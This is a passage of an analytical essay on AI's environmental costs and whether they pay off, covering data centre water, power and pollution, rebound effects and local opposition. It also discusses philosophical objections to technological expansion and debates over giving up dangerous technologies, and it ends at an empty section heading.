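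A town with a large data centre can still face a serious water shortage. In 2021, Google's data centres in the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million US gallons of water, more than a quarter of the city's supply. That was about 0.2% of the IEA's figure for water use by all data centres worldwide. Companies can save water by cooling with sealed circuits and fans instead of evaporation, but this usually takes more electricity. A design that suits a dry town may therefore increase pollution near a power station.

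The IEA expects data centres to account for about 2% of world demand for copper and silicon in 2030, over 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, nearly all of which China refines. AI companies also replace their chips often, and Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. People threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone, so AI would add little to the total, but the harm would fall on miners and recyclers rather than AI users.

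Air pollution shows the same contrast. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI powered its Colossus data centre with gas turbines that had no air permits, near a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide close to the site had risen 79%. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines.

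Power grids are local too. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In Britain, 140 proposed data centre schemes could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build them all, but engineers have to plan the grid before they know which will go ahead.

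### What a query uses

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), roughly what an oven uses in a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, or a fifteenth of a teaspoon. He did not explain how OpenAI had measured this. Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* lists the missing details, including which model Altman meant, what counts as a query, and whether the figure covers cooling or training.

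Google published better-documented figures two months later. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power used to serve Google's Gemini assistant, including power for cooling and idle spare machines. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, so Altman's figures are at least plausible for a short exchange.

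Elsworth and colleagues left out training, outside networks and users' devices, and counted only the water used for cooling in the data centres. They also reported the median, which would stay the same even if the heaviest tenth of prompts used a thousand times more energy. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water for one typical answer, over 170 times Google's figure, but its life-cycle assessment covered much more than cooling water.

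Heavier tasks use much more energy. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. By these estimates, a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh, an answer from a model that reasons at length uses 4.7 Wh, and one job for a coding agent, which may call a model many times, uses 150 Wh. The table multiplies these values by a billion people.

| What each person does daily | Wh per person | Average power, GW | TWh a year |
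| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets 10 short answers | 3.4 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Gets 10 reasoning answers | 47 | 2.0 | 17 |
| Gives an agent 1 coding job | 150 | 6.3 | 55 |
| Gives agents 10 coding jobs | 1,500 | 63 | 548 |

The last two rows are the least certain. The agent figure rests on a few analysts' estimates from their own usage, and a single modelling study supplied nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure. Bahi's values omit training, idle machines and the manufacture of hardware. In experiments reported in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), teams of four agents used only 6.36 times as much energy as a direct query on the same software tasks. An agent's energy use depends heavily on how long people leave it working.

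People can reasonably ignore electricity use when deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question. If a billion people each got ten short answers a day, the answers would use less than 1% of the electricity that AI data centres used in 2025. Most of that electricity must therefore go to training, heavier tasks and other uses of AI, so the per-query figure is of little use to a regulator who needs to know the total to plan power stations.

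Kauf points out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Human reading speed therefore limits how much energy chatbots can usefully consume. This limit doesn't apply to agents, because other machines can use their output.

Altman's own forecast is another reason to expect total consumption to be large. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant", robots will build more robots and data centres, and the cost of intelligence will fall almost to that of electricity.

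### Whether AI will repay its footprint

Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, made a detailed case that it will. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), he and his colleagues examined three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. For each, they compared a business-as-usual path to 2035 with one on which AI improved low-carbon technologies and helped them spread faster. They estimated these savings, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year:

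| Sector | Estimated saving in 2035 |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light road vehicles | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | 3.2–5.4 |

They expected AI and data centres to add between 0.4 and 1.6 billion tonnes, so even the lowest saving is twice the highest cost.

Nearly all the difference between the low and high totals comes from food. The high estimate assumes that AI will help companies make substitutes good and cheap enough to replace much of the meat and dairy people now eat. AI can speed up the search for suitable proteins, but people also have to want the substitutes, and American sales of plant-based meat fell between 2021 and 2024. If food contributed nothing, the savings would still be about 2.3 billion tonnes, mostly from electricity, where Stern and his colleagues assume that AI can raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%.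 They also say that markets alone will not deliver the savings and that governments will have to steer AI towards them.

The IEA made a narrower estimate in 2025, counting only applications that already exist. AI can help find methane leaks, choose better routes for vehicles and cut the energy used to heat and cool a building by around 10%. The IEA calculates that such uses, if widely adopted, could prevent 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. That is four times the emissions it expects from data centres in its base case, and three times what it expects from them if AI grows faster.

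This result assumes widespread adoption. If companies and households achieved only a quarter of the savings, AI would merely offset the data centres' emissions in the base case. The IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption, because many firms lack the data, equipment or skills. A year later, Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* described that gap as still widening.

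Even if AI delivered the savings, they would not justify every data centre. Adjusting a building's heating does not require a model that can prove theorems, and a power company could use AI to manage its grid even if nobody ever built superhuman AI. The IEA's estimate is therefore a good argument for particular uses of AI, but a weak one for a race towards the singularity. Proponents of that race also have to argue that more powerful systems will make discoveries that today's cannot, and the IEA's estimate excludes such breakthroughs.

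Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, appealed to AI's promised environmental benefits at an energy summit in Washington in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." His argument has some merit because closing every data centre in the world would cut today's fuel emissions by only 0.5%, and a discovery that cut them by 2% would save four times as much.

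But conservation is still useful when a climate goal is out of reach, because missing the goal by a little does less damage than missing it by a lot. Schmidt's pessimism about politics also weakens his bet. If governments are too disorganised to save energy, they may be too disorganised to spread the tools that Stern and the IEA describe. His best reply would be that a cheap enough invention spreads without much organisation, as solar panels have begun to do. That is possible, but nobody can estimate the odds of an invention that AI has not yet made, and the power stations for AI are already running. Governments could also combine AI with conservation by letting companies build data centres but requiring clean power for them.

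### The rebound effect

Proponents also expect AI to become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt to Google's AI fell by a factor of 33 in one year. Total energy use falls only if use of AI grows more slowly than its efficiency, and the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use, makes that less likely.

Suppose an AI service uses 100 units of electricity a day, and engineers cut the energy per answer by three quarters. If people ask as many questions as before, the service uses 25 units and saves 75. If cheaper answers lead people to ask twice as many questions, it uses 50 units, so the rebound cancels a third of the saving. With four times as many questions, there is no saving, and with six times as many, the service uses 150 units, more than at the start.

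The last case is known as Jevons' paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied his argument to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). When computing becomes cheaper, companies can put AI into more products and run larger models. The researchers conclude that technical efficiency alone cannot guarantee a smaller footprint, and that people have to study how businesses and customers respond. They also want to count indirect effects. For example, if AI makes advertising more persuasive, the extra goods people buy may cause more pollution than the computers do.

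Recent figures fit their argument. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. At that rate of improvement, they did at least 15 times as much work as the year before. Not all of this increase is rebound, because some of the new users would have come even if efficiency had stayed the same. But if each task had still used as much energy as before, companies could hardly have afforded to offer many of the more energy-intensive services.

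Efficiency gains have sometimes nearly offset the growth in computing. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres had grown more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had risen only about 6%. Demand for AI may also level off one day, but it has not done so yet, and people who expect a singularity have little reason to assume it will, since they predict that machines will create ever more work for other machines.

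The rebound can extend to the whole economy. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if the obstacles disappeared. In the same report, it estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4%. At the upper end, that growth would cancel the savings. The IEA stresses that energy policy matters more than either effect, so a government that wants lower emissions would do better to limit them directly than to wait for AI to become efficient.

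### Campaigns against data centres

Most campaigns begin with residents who object to one project. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, found that opponents had blocked or delayed American data center projects worth $98 billion between late March and June 2025. In an earlier count, 55% of the officials who had publicly opposed projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

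In Tucson, Arizona, the No Desert Data Center Coalition campaigned against Project Blue, a large development linked to Amazon, because of the project's demand for water and power. In August 2025, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that used much less water. In Memphis, the civil rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue xAI for running turbines without permits and demanded that it stop.

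Other places passed temporary bans. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for a year, and Madison, Wisconsin, and New Orleans adopted one-year moratoria in January 2026. Maine's legislature voted in April to pause large data centres across the state until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

In December 2025 more than 230 groups, led by Food & Water Watch and including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, demanded that Congress impose a national moratorium on new data centres until the government had adequate rules for them. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium the same month, saying it would give democracy "a chance to catch up". In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt construction until Congress had passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment, and to guard against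 the dangers of AI.

Companies sometimes withdrew proposals, as Google did in Indianapolis in September 2025, minutes before the council was due to vote. They also offered better terms. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills, to replace more water than it used, and to stop asking towns for cuts in property tax. Several of its rivals made similar promises about electricity at the White House in March. Such promises could satisfy people who worry about their bills, provided that regulators can check whether the companies keep them, but they do not address the objections of people who do not want the AI itself.

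Nobody has reliably counted how many campaigners belong to each group. Most local disputes are about electricity bills, water, noise, farmland and tax breaks, and most of the bans last only long enough for officials to write new planning rules. The demands in these disputes would still allow data centres to be built later or elsewhere. The national campaigns include more people who object to AI's effects on jobs and democracy, or who want governments to ban superintelligence. Anarchists such as ziq, who would dismantle data centres, appear to be a small minority.

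What people say at a planning meeting is also an imperfect guide to their motives. A council can refuse a project because of noise or water, but usually not because its members fear superhuman machines, so an opponent of AI has good reason to talk about water.

Local campaigns slow AI as a whole only if companies run short of other places to build. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres that companies are now building in the United States, and all but two of them are no more than 65 kilometres from a city with at least 100,000 people. Most of these projects therefore have many neighbours who could object, but a company that loses in one county can still apply in another.

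## Whether wild nature should limit technological expansion

Companies could answer many of the campaigners' complaints by running data centres on clean power and cooling them without scarce water. Some environmentalists would object even if clean energy were unlimited, because they believe that turning the living world into material for machines is wrong in itself.

*Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) comes close to this position. Rebecca Solnit, an American essayist, wrote it in September, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI think it could kill everyone. Her subtitle sets "the worshippers of machines" against human beings. She wants people to focus on the destruction AI companies are causing now instead of possible future dangers. Her examples include a data centre campus that Amazon plans in Texas, with 35 gas turbines supplying 7.65 gigawatts.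 She dismisses the promise that AI will find climate solutions because she thinks people already have the ones they need. This part of her case would be much weaker if Amazon replaced the turbines with solar panels. The word "worshippers" suggests a deeper complaint, which other writers have developed.

### Three grounds for the objection

In *The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement*, Næss (1973) called the fight against pollution and resource depletion "shallow" when its main aim is the health and affluence of people in rich countries. Deep ecology starts from the principle that all living things have an "equal right to live and blossom". Næss qualified this with "in principle" because nobody can live without some killing and exploitation. Philosophy Break quotes his later explanation that he might kill a mosquito on his baby's face but would never claim a higher right to life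 than the mosquito's. Under deep ecology's 1984 platform, people may reduce the richness and diversity of life only to satisfy vital needs.

Næss wrote that the movement's norms do not follow from ecology "by logic or induction", and that field-workers find the equal right intuitively obvious. He did not oppose technology, and thought ecologically responsible policies would require exponential growth in technical skill, though in new directions.

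The philosopher Richard Routley tested a similar intuition in the same year. In his thought experiment, the last man on Earth destroys every living thing he can before he dies. No other person suffers, yet many people feel that the man does wrong. Sympathy for animals in pain may explain some of this feeling, but it tends to persist even if only trees are left. The example supports the claim that living things have some value apart from their use to people. It doesn't show that the value is equal, or that it outweighs everything else.

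Kaczynski's argument starts from opposition to technology. His manifesto, signed "FC", defines wild nature as those aspects of the Earth and its living things that function free of human management and control, including the parts of human nature that organised society does not regulate. He adopts it as an ideal for largely strategic reasons. A movement needs something to be for, nature is popular, and it "takes care of itself", so revolutionaries need not design a new society. In *The Coming Revolution*, he suggests that reverence for nature might also fill a spiritual vacuum, although the manifesto warns against inventing a religion that nobody really believes.

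Kaczynski objects to the power of large organisations over nature, and wants individuals and small groups to have more power, such as the ability to track game and find edible roots. Unlike many environmentalists, he does not ask people to be humble before nature. But he never explains why an uncontrolled forest is better than a controlled one. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen (2019) finds the same gap throughout Kaczynski's work. Kaczynski worries that modern people depend on power stations that might fail, but not that their ancestors depended on rain that might not come. Moen concludes that Kaczynski treats technology as bad almost automatically, without arguing for this view.

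Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental activist, began with an argument closer to Næss's. In his 2012 essay *Dark Ecology*, he insisted that nature has value beyond its usefulness. He also admitted he found Kaczynski's reasoning worryingly convincing, though he rejected the bombings. He joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, and his 2025 book *Against the Machine* gives religious grounds for the objection.

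The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* quotes Kingsnorth's description of the Machine as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance", and says he also sees it as a new god that people have enthroned in place of older ones. The Christian magazine *Touchstone* reprinted his related essay, *Against the Machine*, at the end of 2026. The essay opens with Vinge's 1993 paper, and its subtitle calls for refusing the temptation to "make and be gods". On this view, the singularity would be idolatry even if it caused no pollution.

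Reviewers have found his remedy thin. Resurgence's *Rerouting to find meaning* says he wants people to reclaim their old bonds with nature and God, but asks how they can do this. Perlot, in *Against The Machine*, complains that readers get little advice beyond embracing "past, people, place, and prayer". Kirkus Reviews objects to his dismissal of science as an ideology, since science may be the only thing that can prevent the worst effects of climate change.

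### What makes human change unnatural

All three writers need some way to distinguish a forest from a data centre, because people are animals and other organisms have also transformed the planet. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the life that existed then. John Stuart Mill explained the difficulty in an essay published in 1874. If "nature" means everything that happens, whatever people do is natural, but if it means only what happens without people, a hut is as unnatural as a computer.

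Kaczynski defines wild nature using Mill's second meaning, with odd results. When rangers remove rats from an island to save its seabirds, they increase human control, so by Kaczynski's definition they make the island less wild. Næss could approve of the rangers, if reluctantly, because he also valued diversity.

Kingsnorth says that people value the Amazon because it is "self-willed", not because it is untouched. Tribes have lived there for millennia, but they live in it and from it without controlling it. Archaeologists have found that earlier inhabitants enriched some of the soil and probably planted many of the useful trees, so the forest is partly a human creation. But self-will is a matter of degree, and a forest can keep most of it after people have planted some trees. A data centre has none, because its owners decide what every part of it is for. Valuing self-will therefore doesn't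 require human beings to be outside nature. Kingsnorth still has to persuade people that self-will is worth protecting, and someone who doesn't share that intuition may see the forest only as land that nobody is using efficiently.

### Turning matter into intelligence

Kurzweil's forecast is the extreme case of such use. The opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides history into six epochs, which begin with physics and chemistry and end when "the universe wakes up". In the last epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows, turning the universe's "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) said that one could call this an end in itself. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he expects people to saturate the Earth and the solar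 system sometime in the 22nd century, which, taken literally, includes the forests.

If the matter is a lifeless asteroid, it is hard to say who or what the change harms. Næss's right to live and blossom does not apply to bare rock, though he used "life" loosely enough to include rivers and landscapes. Kaczynski's definition covers only the Earth. Both could oppose the industry that did the work, but not on behalf of the asteroid. Kingsnorth's objection still applies, because people who remake the cosmos to become gods commit the same sin whatever material they use. His objection will mainly persuade readers who share some of his religious beliefs.

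*The Second Creation and the Destruction of Worlds* (Marres, 2026) asks, in more secular terms, why technology's elites assume that the world is theirs to transform. Following the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, Noortje Marres traces this ambition back through modern experimental science. Her examples include satellites that would light up the Earth at night. The ambition's history cannot show that it is wrong, but her question is fair. Kurzweil, for example, calls matter "dumb" without explaining why intelligent beings are entitled to all of it.

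Turning a forest into computing hardware would kill many animals, and species that took millions of years to evolve may disappear. Kurzweil could offer to scan the forest first and run an exact simulation. Næss held that organisms are knots in a web of relations and would not be the same things without those relations, so a simulation that reproduced them might satisfy that part of his theory. But the real trees and animals would still be dead, and the copy would not be wild, because whoever ran the computer could edit it or switch it off.

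Saturating the Earth also does not look like a vital need, if it is an end in itself. Kurzweil could reply that uploaded people would need computing power as others need food. That reply would justify clearing any amount of forest, since the number of uploaded people could keep growing. Næss and Sessions had already rejected such reasoning for ordinary people in their platform, which calls for a smaller human population.

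Leaving the Earth alone would deprive Kurzweil's project of very little matter or energy. All living things together have a dry mass of about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly one part in five billion of the planet's mass. The Earth makes up about 0.2% of the matter in the planets and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation growing 30% a year would run out of planetary matter only about three days sooner if it spared the Earth. Anyone who refused such an exception would need a very strong reason. But expansion starts on Earth, which has the cheapest land, water and metal for the first few decades, so sparing it would hinder expansion most when living things most needed the protection.

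### Answers that deny wild nature's value

Istvan's position has hardened. In the *Motherboard* column he wrote before debating Zerzan, he said that most people care about the Earth but care more about how long and how well they and their loved ones live. He still supported technological fixes that would bring people into balance with the environment. In his 2019 essay "Environmentalists Are Wrong: Nature Isn't Sacred and We Should Replace It", he blamed biology for ageing and death.

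Istvan is right that natural processes are often terrible, and that nobody should tolerate malaria just because it is natural. But most of the objection does not depend on anything being sacred. Someone can think a forest has value without thinking that value is unlimited, as people already do with old buildings. Istvan would have to show that the forest's own value is zero, or at least less than the value of what would replace it, and he cannot show this by pointing to the cruelty of disease.

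The British philosopher David Pearce poses a more serious challenge. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He has since suggested genetically altering predators so that they no longer kill, and controlling the fertility of their former prey to prevent starvation. Pearce agrees with Næss that animals matter apart from their use to people, but disagrees about what matters in them. He values how their lives feel and gives wildness no value of its own.

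The equal right to live and blossom is hard to apply to predators, since a lion lives by killing zebras and other animals. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, yet in a stable population only about two of her young survive to breed. Nobody knows how much the others feel, if anything, but defenders of wild nature cannot dismiss their possible suffering just because it is natural. They have to argue that wild lives are often good, or that wildness is worth some pain.

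They can also point to what Næss called "profound human ignorance" of how living things affect one another. If people made a mistake in redesigning predators, they could cause more suffering than they prevented. Pearce's plan would also require permanent management of every ecosystem, which would end wild nature as Kaczynski defines it, even if no one built machines on wild land. However, Pearce disagrees with Kurzweil on this point because he doubts that ordinary digital computers can be conscious. He would expect turning a forest into such computers to destroy its animals' minds without creating new ones.

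### Answers that accept its value

Kelly calls the world's whole system of technology the technium and regards it as a continuation of evolution and a seventh kingdom of life. Kaczynski quotes Kelly's remark that most of space is empty because it "is waiting to be filled" by living things and technology, and complains that Kelly's writing is often too vague to mean much. On a charitable reading, Kelly means that technology extends tendencies already present in life, such as growing diversity and complexity.

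Even if Kelly is right that technology is a continuation of life, it can still destroy the life that came before it. Rats are part of life too, and they have wiped out many island birds. Kelly values the technium for its diversity, and by that standard people would lose a great deal by replacing a forest's thousands of species with one material arranged for computing. His argument is much stronger for expansion into empty space.

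Ecomodernists claim that advanced technology is the best way to protect nature. In *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), 18 writers and researchers, including Stewart Brand and Mark Lynas, professed a deep love of the natural world and argued that intensive farming, nuclear power and dense cities let people live well on less land. Kingsnorth had attacked several of them in *Dark Ecology* as "neo-environmentalists", along with Peter Kareiva, then chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy. Kareiva wanted conservation to enhance the natural systems that benefit the most people. This goal would not protect a forest from the technological expansion Kurzweil predicts, because people who value a forest only for its benefits to them can replace it once machines provide more.

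There is fairly good evidence for land sparing in food production. The world's cereal harvest has more than tripled since 1961, while the land under cereals has grown by only about 15%. In 2011, Ben Phalan and his colleagues compared birds and trees in Ghana and India, and found that more species would do well if farmers got high yields from a small area and left the rest wild than if they farmed less intensively everywhere. Kingsnorth answers that each fix creates a new problem. He writes that the high-yield farming of the 1960s may have fed a billion people, but it also brought pesticides that killed wildlife and left farmers with a larger population to feed. Yet he concedes that small-scale methods could not support nine billion people who want middle-class lives.

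High yields alone do not protect the spared land, because cheaper food can raise demand enough to cancel the saving (the rebound effect). Protection also depends heavily on law, as Brazil shows. Between 2004 and 2012, yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% while the national soybean harvest grew. The government had created reserves and fined illegal loggers, and traders had agreed not to buy soybeans from newly cleared land. After a later government weakened enforcement, deforestation rose to nearly three times the 2012 level by 2021, then fell again once enforcement returned.

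Such laws would be harder to uphold against computing than against farming, because a company that expects intelligence to fill the solar system would never have enough land. Ecomodernists could still consistently support a singularity if they insisted on legal limits that held during the boom, when breaking them would be most profitable.

Kingsnorth quotes Kaczynski's view that only eliminating the technological system could save wilderness permanently. Brazil's record supports this view to the extent that a law protects a forest only while a government enforces it. But Kaczynski cannot promise permanent protection either, since he admits in his manifesto that pre-industrial societies can do significant damage to nature and that nobody can control whether industry returns in 500 or 1,000 years.

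## Proposals to give up dangerous technologies

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology or a field of research, wherever the work takes place, whereas nature reserves and logging fines limit only where people may use machines. Joy made the best-known proposal for relinquishment in *Wired* in April 2000, after Kaczynski's passage about dependence on machines troubled him.

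### What Joy proposed

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, a field in which he included intelligent machines. He wanted to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", even if that meant limiting the pursuit of knowledge. He did not want to end all work in these fields, and he thought golden rice, which scientists had engineered to supply vitamin A, was probably a good thing. His main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would use it to make a plague. But he never said exactly which projects should stop.

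Joy thought these technologies posed a different threat from nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a replicator that copied itself every hour would number nearly 17 million after a day if nothing stopped it. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and secret information, whereas he expected that a small group could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Companies were developing them for profit, so governments could not confine the dangerous work to national laboratories.

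Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment but concluded that it was the only realistic choice. People could leave the Earth, but they might take the danger with them. They could also build defences, such as the "immune system" of nanomachines that Drexler had suggested, but Joy feared that such a system might itself attack living things.

To check compliance, Joy wanted inspections of computer networks and buildings on an unprecedented scale. Companies that had to open their work to inspectors would need new legal protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if doing so badly harmed them personally. Joy admitted that many people would resist the loss of privacy, and that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

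That is a serious problem for AI, because the same computers can train a model for designing medicines and a model that might escape control. But Joy has so far been wrong that dangerous AI would need no large facilities. Companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which inspectors could easily find. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability, so any limit on computing power would have to tighten over time.

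### McKibben's case for stopping

The Nation's *Germline Warfare* notes that McKibben's *Enough* partly follows Joy's analysis. Joy mainly feared catastrophe, but McKibben would object to some technologies even if they worked safely. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* quotes McKibben's proposal that people in the West declare that they have enough ease, possessions, intelligence and capability, and that most of them live long enough.

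McKibben's main argument is about meaning. In an excerpt from *Enough*, he imagines a sixteen-year-old girl whose parents paid for genes that raise her serotonin. When she feels happy, she can't tell whether the happiness is her own or comes from the genes they bought. In a review of the book, Chessa (2004) replies that everyone's genes influence their moods, and that knowing this doesn't seem to distress people much. McKibben would need to explain why it is worse if somebody chose the genes. Chessa allows that parents' expectations might put too much pressure on a child, but finds it hard to turn this into a strong argument.

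Twenty years later, McKibben's *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient--Even Lovely* applied the idea to AI and supported a pause. Admirers of AI often cite its success in working out protein structures, which could speed up the search for drugs. McKibben asks why people cannot wait a generation or two for human scientists to do the same. He admits that some patients would die because a drug came too late, but he thinks avoiding extinction matters more. This comparison is fair if AI carries a substantial risk of extinction. Without that risk, he would have to justify those deaths by arguing that the world already had enough medicine.

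McKibben gives three precedents for refusing a technology. Ming China abandoned its ocean-going fleets in the fifteenth century, Japan turned away from guns in the seventeenth, and the Amish still decide together which technologies to accept. In Reason's *Enough Already*, the science writer Ronald Bailey objects that autocrats imposed the choice in China and Japan, and that the Chinese emperors made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts. According to The Christian Science Monitor, McKibben admits that only authoritarian governments have come close to succeeding. Even they could not always bind their successors. The emperor who halted the Chinese voyages in 1424 died the next year, and his son sent out one more fleet.

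The Amish decide which technologies to accept without a despot. Bailey thinks they prove that people who dislike a technology can refuse it and leave everyone else alone. That works for a technology that mainly affects the people who choose it, as a life-extending drug might, but not for superhuman AI, which would change the world even for an Amish farmer who never touched a computer.

### Whether people can keep only the good parts

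Kaczynski thinks it is impossible to give up only some technologies because every part of modern technology depends on the others. In his example, medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, as well as expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can provide.

Medicine depends on all these things, but they do not all depend on one another. Chemists can make antibiotics without making nerve gas. Engineers can sometimes remove a dangerous step from a useful process. For decades, suppliers of the most widely used isotope for medical scans made it with highly enriched uranium, which bomb-makers could also use. By 2023 all the major producers had switched to uranium unsuitable for bombs, and hospitals continued to perform the scans.

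Kaczynski's premise does support the more modest conclusion that each generation has to renew the refusal, because a society that keeps its chemistry, computers and scientists can return to whatever it gave up. He adds in the manifesto that each new advance seems desirable by itself, even if technology as a whole is reducing people's freedom. Anyone who wants a lasting ban must therefore persuade people to keep giving up benefits they can see to avoid a harm that might never have happened anyway.

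In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil quotes and largely accepts the premise that the good and bad parts of technology cannot be separated, yet he wants to keep nearly all technology. If the parts were literally inseparable, his own narrower prohibitions could not work either. He must mean that people cannot give up a whole field such as nanotechnology without losing its benefits, but can give up particular designs within it. This position is reasonable, and much closer to Joy's than to Kaczynski's. Kurzweil himself says that he and Joy disagree only about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

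### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil first asks whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that researchers are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same methods. Most people would say no, but Joy had not proposed this and had praised the promise of such treatments. Still, the question shows why Joy needed to say which projects he would stop.

He next argues that companies and countries fall behind if they stop developing technology. This is a good reason to keep technological progress as a whole, but giving up a single product may set them back very little. The argument is stronger for superhuman AI than it was for nanotechnology, because a machine that could do everyone's work would be worth more than any previous product.

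Kurzweil warns that broad bans would drive research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the dangerous expertise. This is plausible for work that can be done in a college biology laboratory, but less so for AI that requires a data centre, unless someone steals or publishes a finished model.

Kurzweil's alternative is "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example is a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also liked the "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. A machine with this design would have to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not reproduce by itself. Bacteria carry their own instructions in their DNA, so this safeguard could make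 nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in one respect.

A malicious developer would ignore both safeguards, so Kurzweil would add regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance. He is reassured by the record of computer viruses, which he says cause damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He concedes that viruses rarely kill anyone, but expects people to respond more vigorously to deadlier threats. Another problem with the comparison is that programmers often learn how to stop a virus after it has attacked somebody, whereas people might not survive the first attack by an engineered plague or a hostile superintelligence.

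In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), Kurzweil says that fine-grained relinquishment will not solve these problems by itself but will give people more time to develop defences. Vinge likes the idea of granularity, but warns against any kind that needs "nonrelinquished enforcement". He apparently means that the enforcers would have to keep the technology they denied to everyone else.

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, rejected relinquishment for a different reason. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, his exchange with Kurzweil, he argues that people have been unable to judge where technologies are headed, so they should not give one up because of reasoning alone. However, this inability also means that they cannot rule out a disaster.

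### More's objection to enforcement

The transhumanist philosopher Max More argues that relinquishment is unworkable and unethical. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he writes that six billion people will never all agree to give up technologies that offer such large medical and military benefits. He therefore calls a voluntary ban a "utopian fantasy" and says that adding coercion turns it into a "frightening dystopia".

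Governments inspect chemical plants and arrest people who build bombs without becoming tyrannies. Enforcement has to be more intrusive when the forbidden work is easier to hide. Governments could inspect a few hundred large data centres without searching anyone's home, but if someone could build superhuman AI on a laptop, governments would have to choose between mass surveillance and an ineffective ban.

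More's second worry is that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to tyrants. Some simple algebra shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if nobody attempts relinquishment, *q* the risk if people attempt it and fail, and *s* the chance that they succeed. If success removes the risk entirely, an attempt makes people safer only when

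(1 − s)q < p, or s > 1 − p/q

Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. Suppose the risk is 30% and giving up the dangerous technologies would eliminate it. If a failed attempt would raise the risk to 40%, the attempt needs more than a 25% chance of success to reduce the overall risk. If failure would raise it only to 31%, a 4% chance is enough. Max More thinks a global attempt has practically no chance of success and expects failure to be very dangerous, so he would accelerate development in open societies and work on defences.

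More also describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity that technology could end. He would not necessarily support relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he considers mere survival inadequate. A mountain climber can choose to risk death, but More is discussing a risk to everyone, including people who do not share his ambitions.

### When restraint has worked

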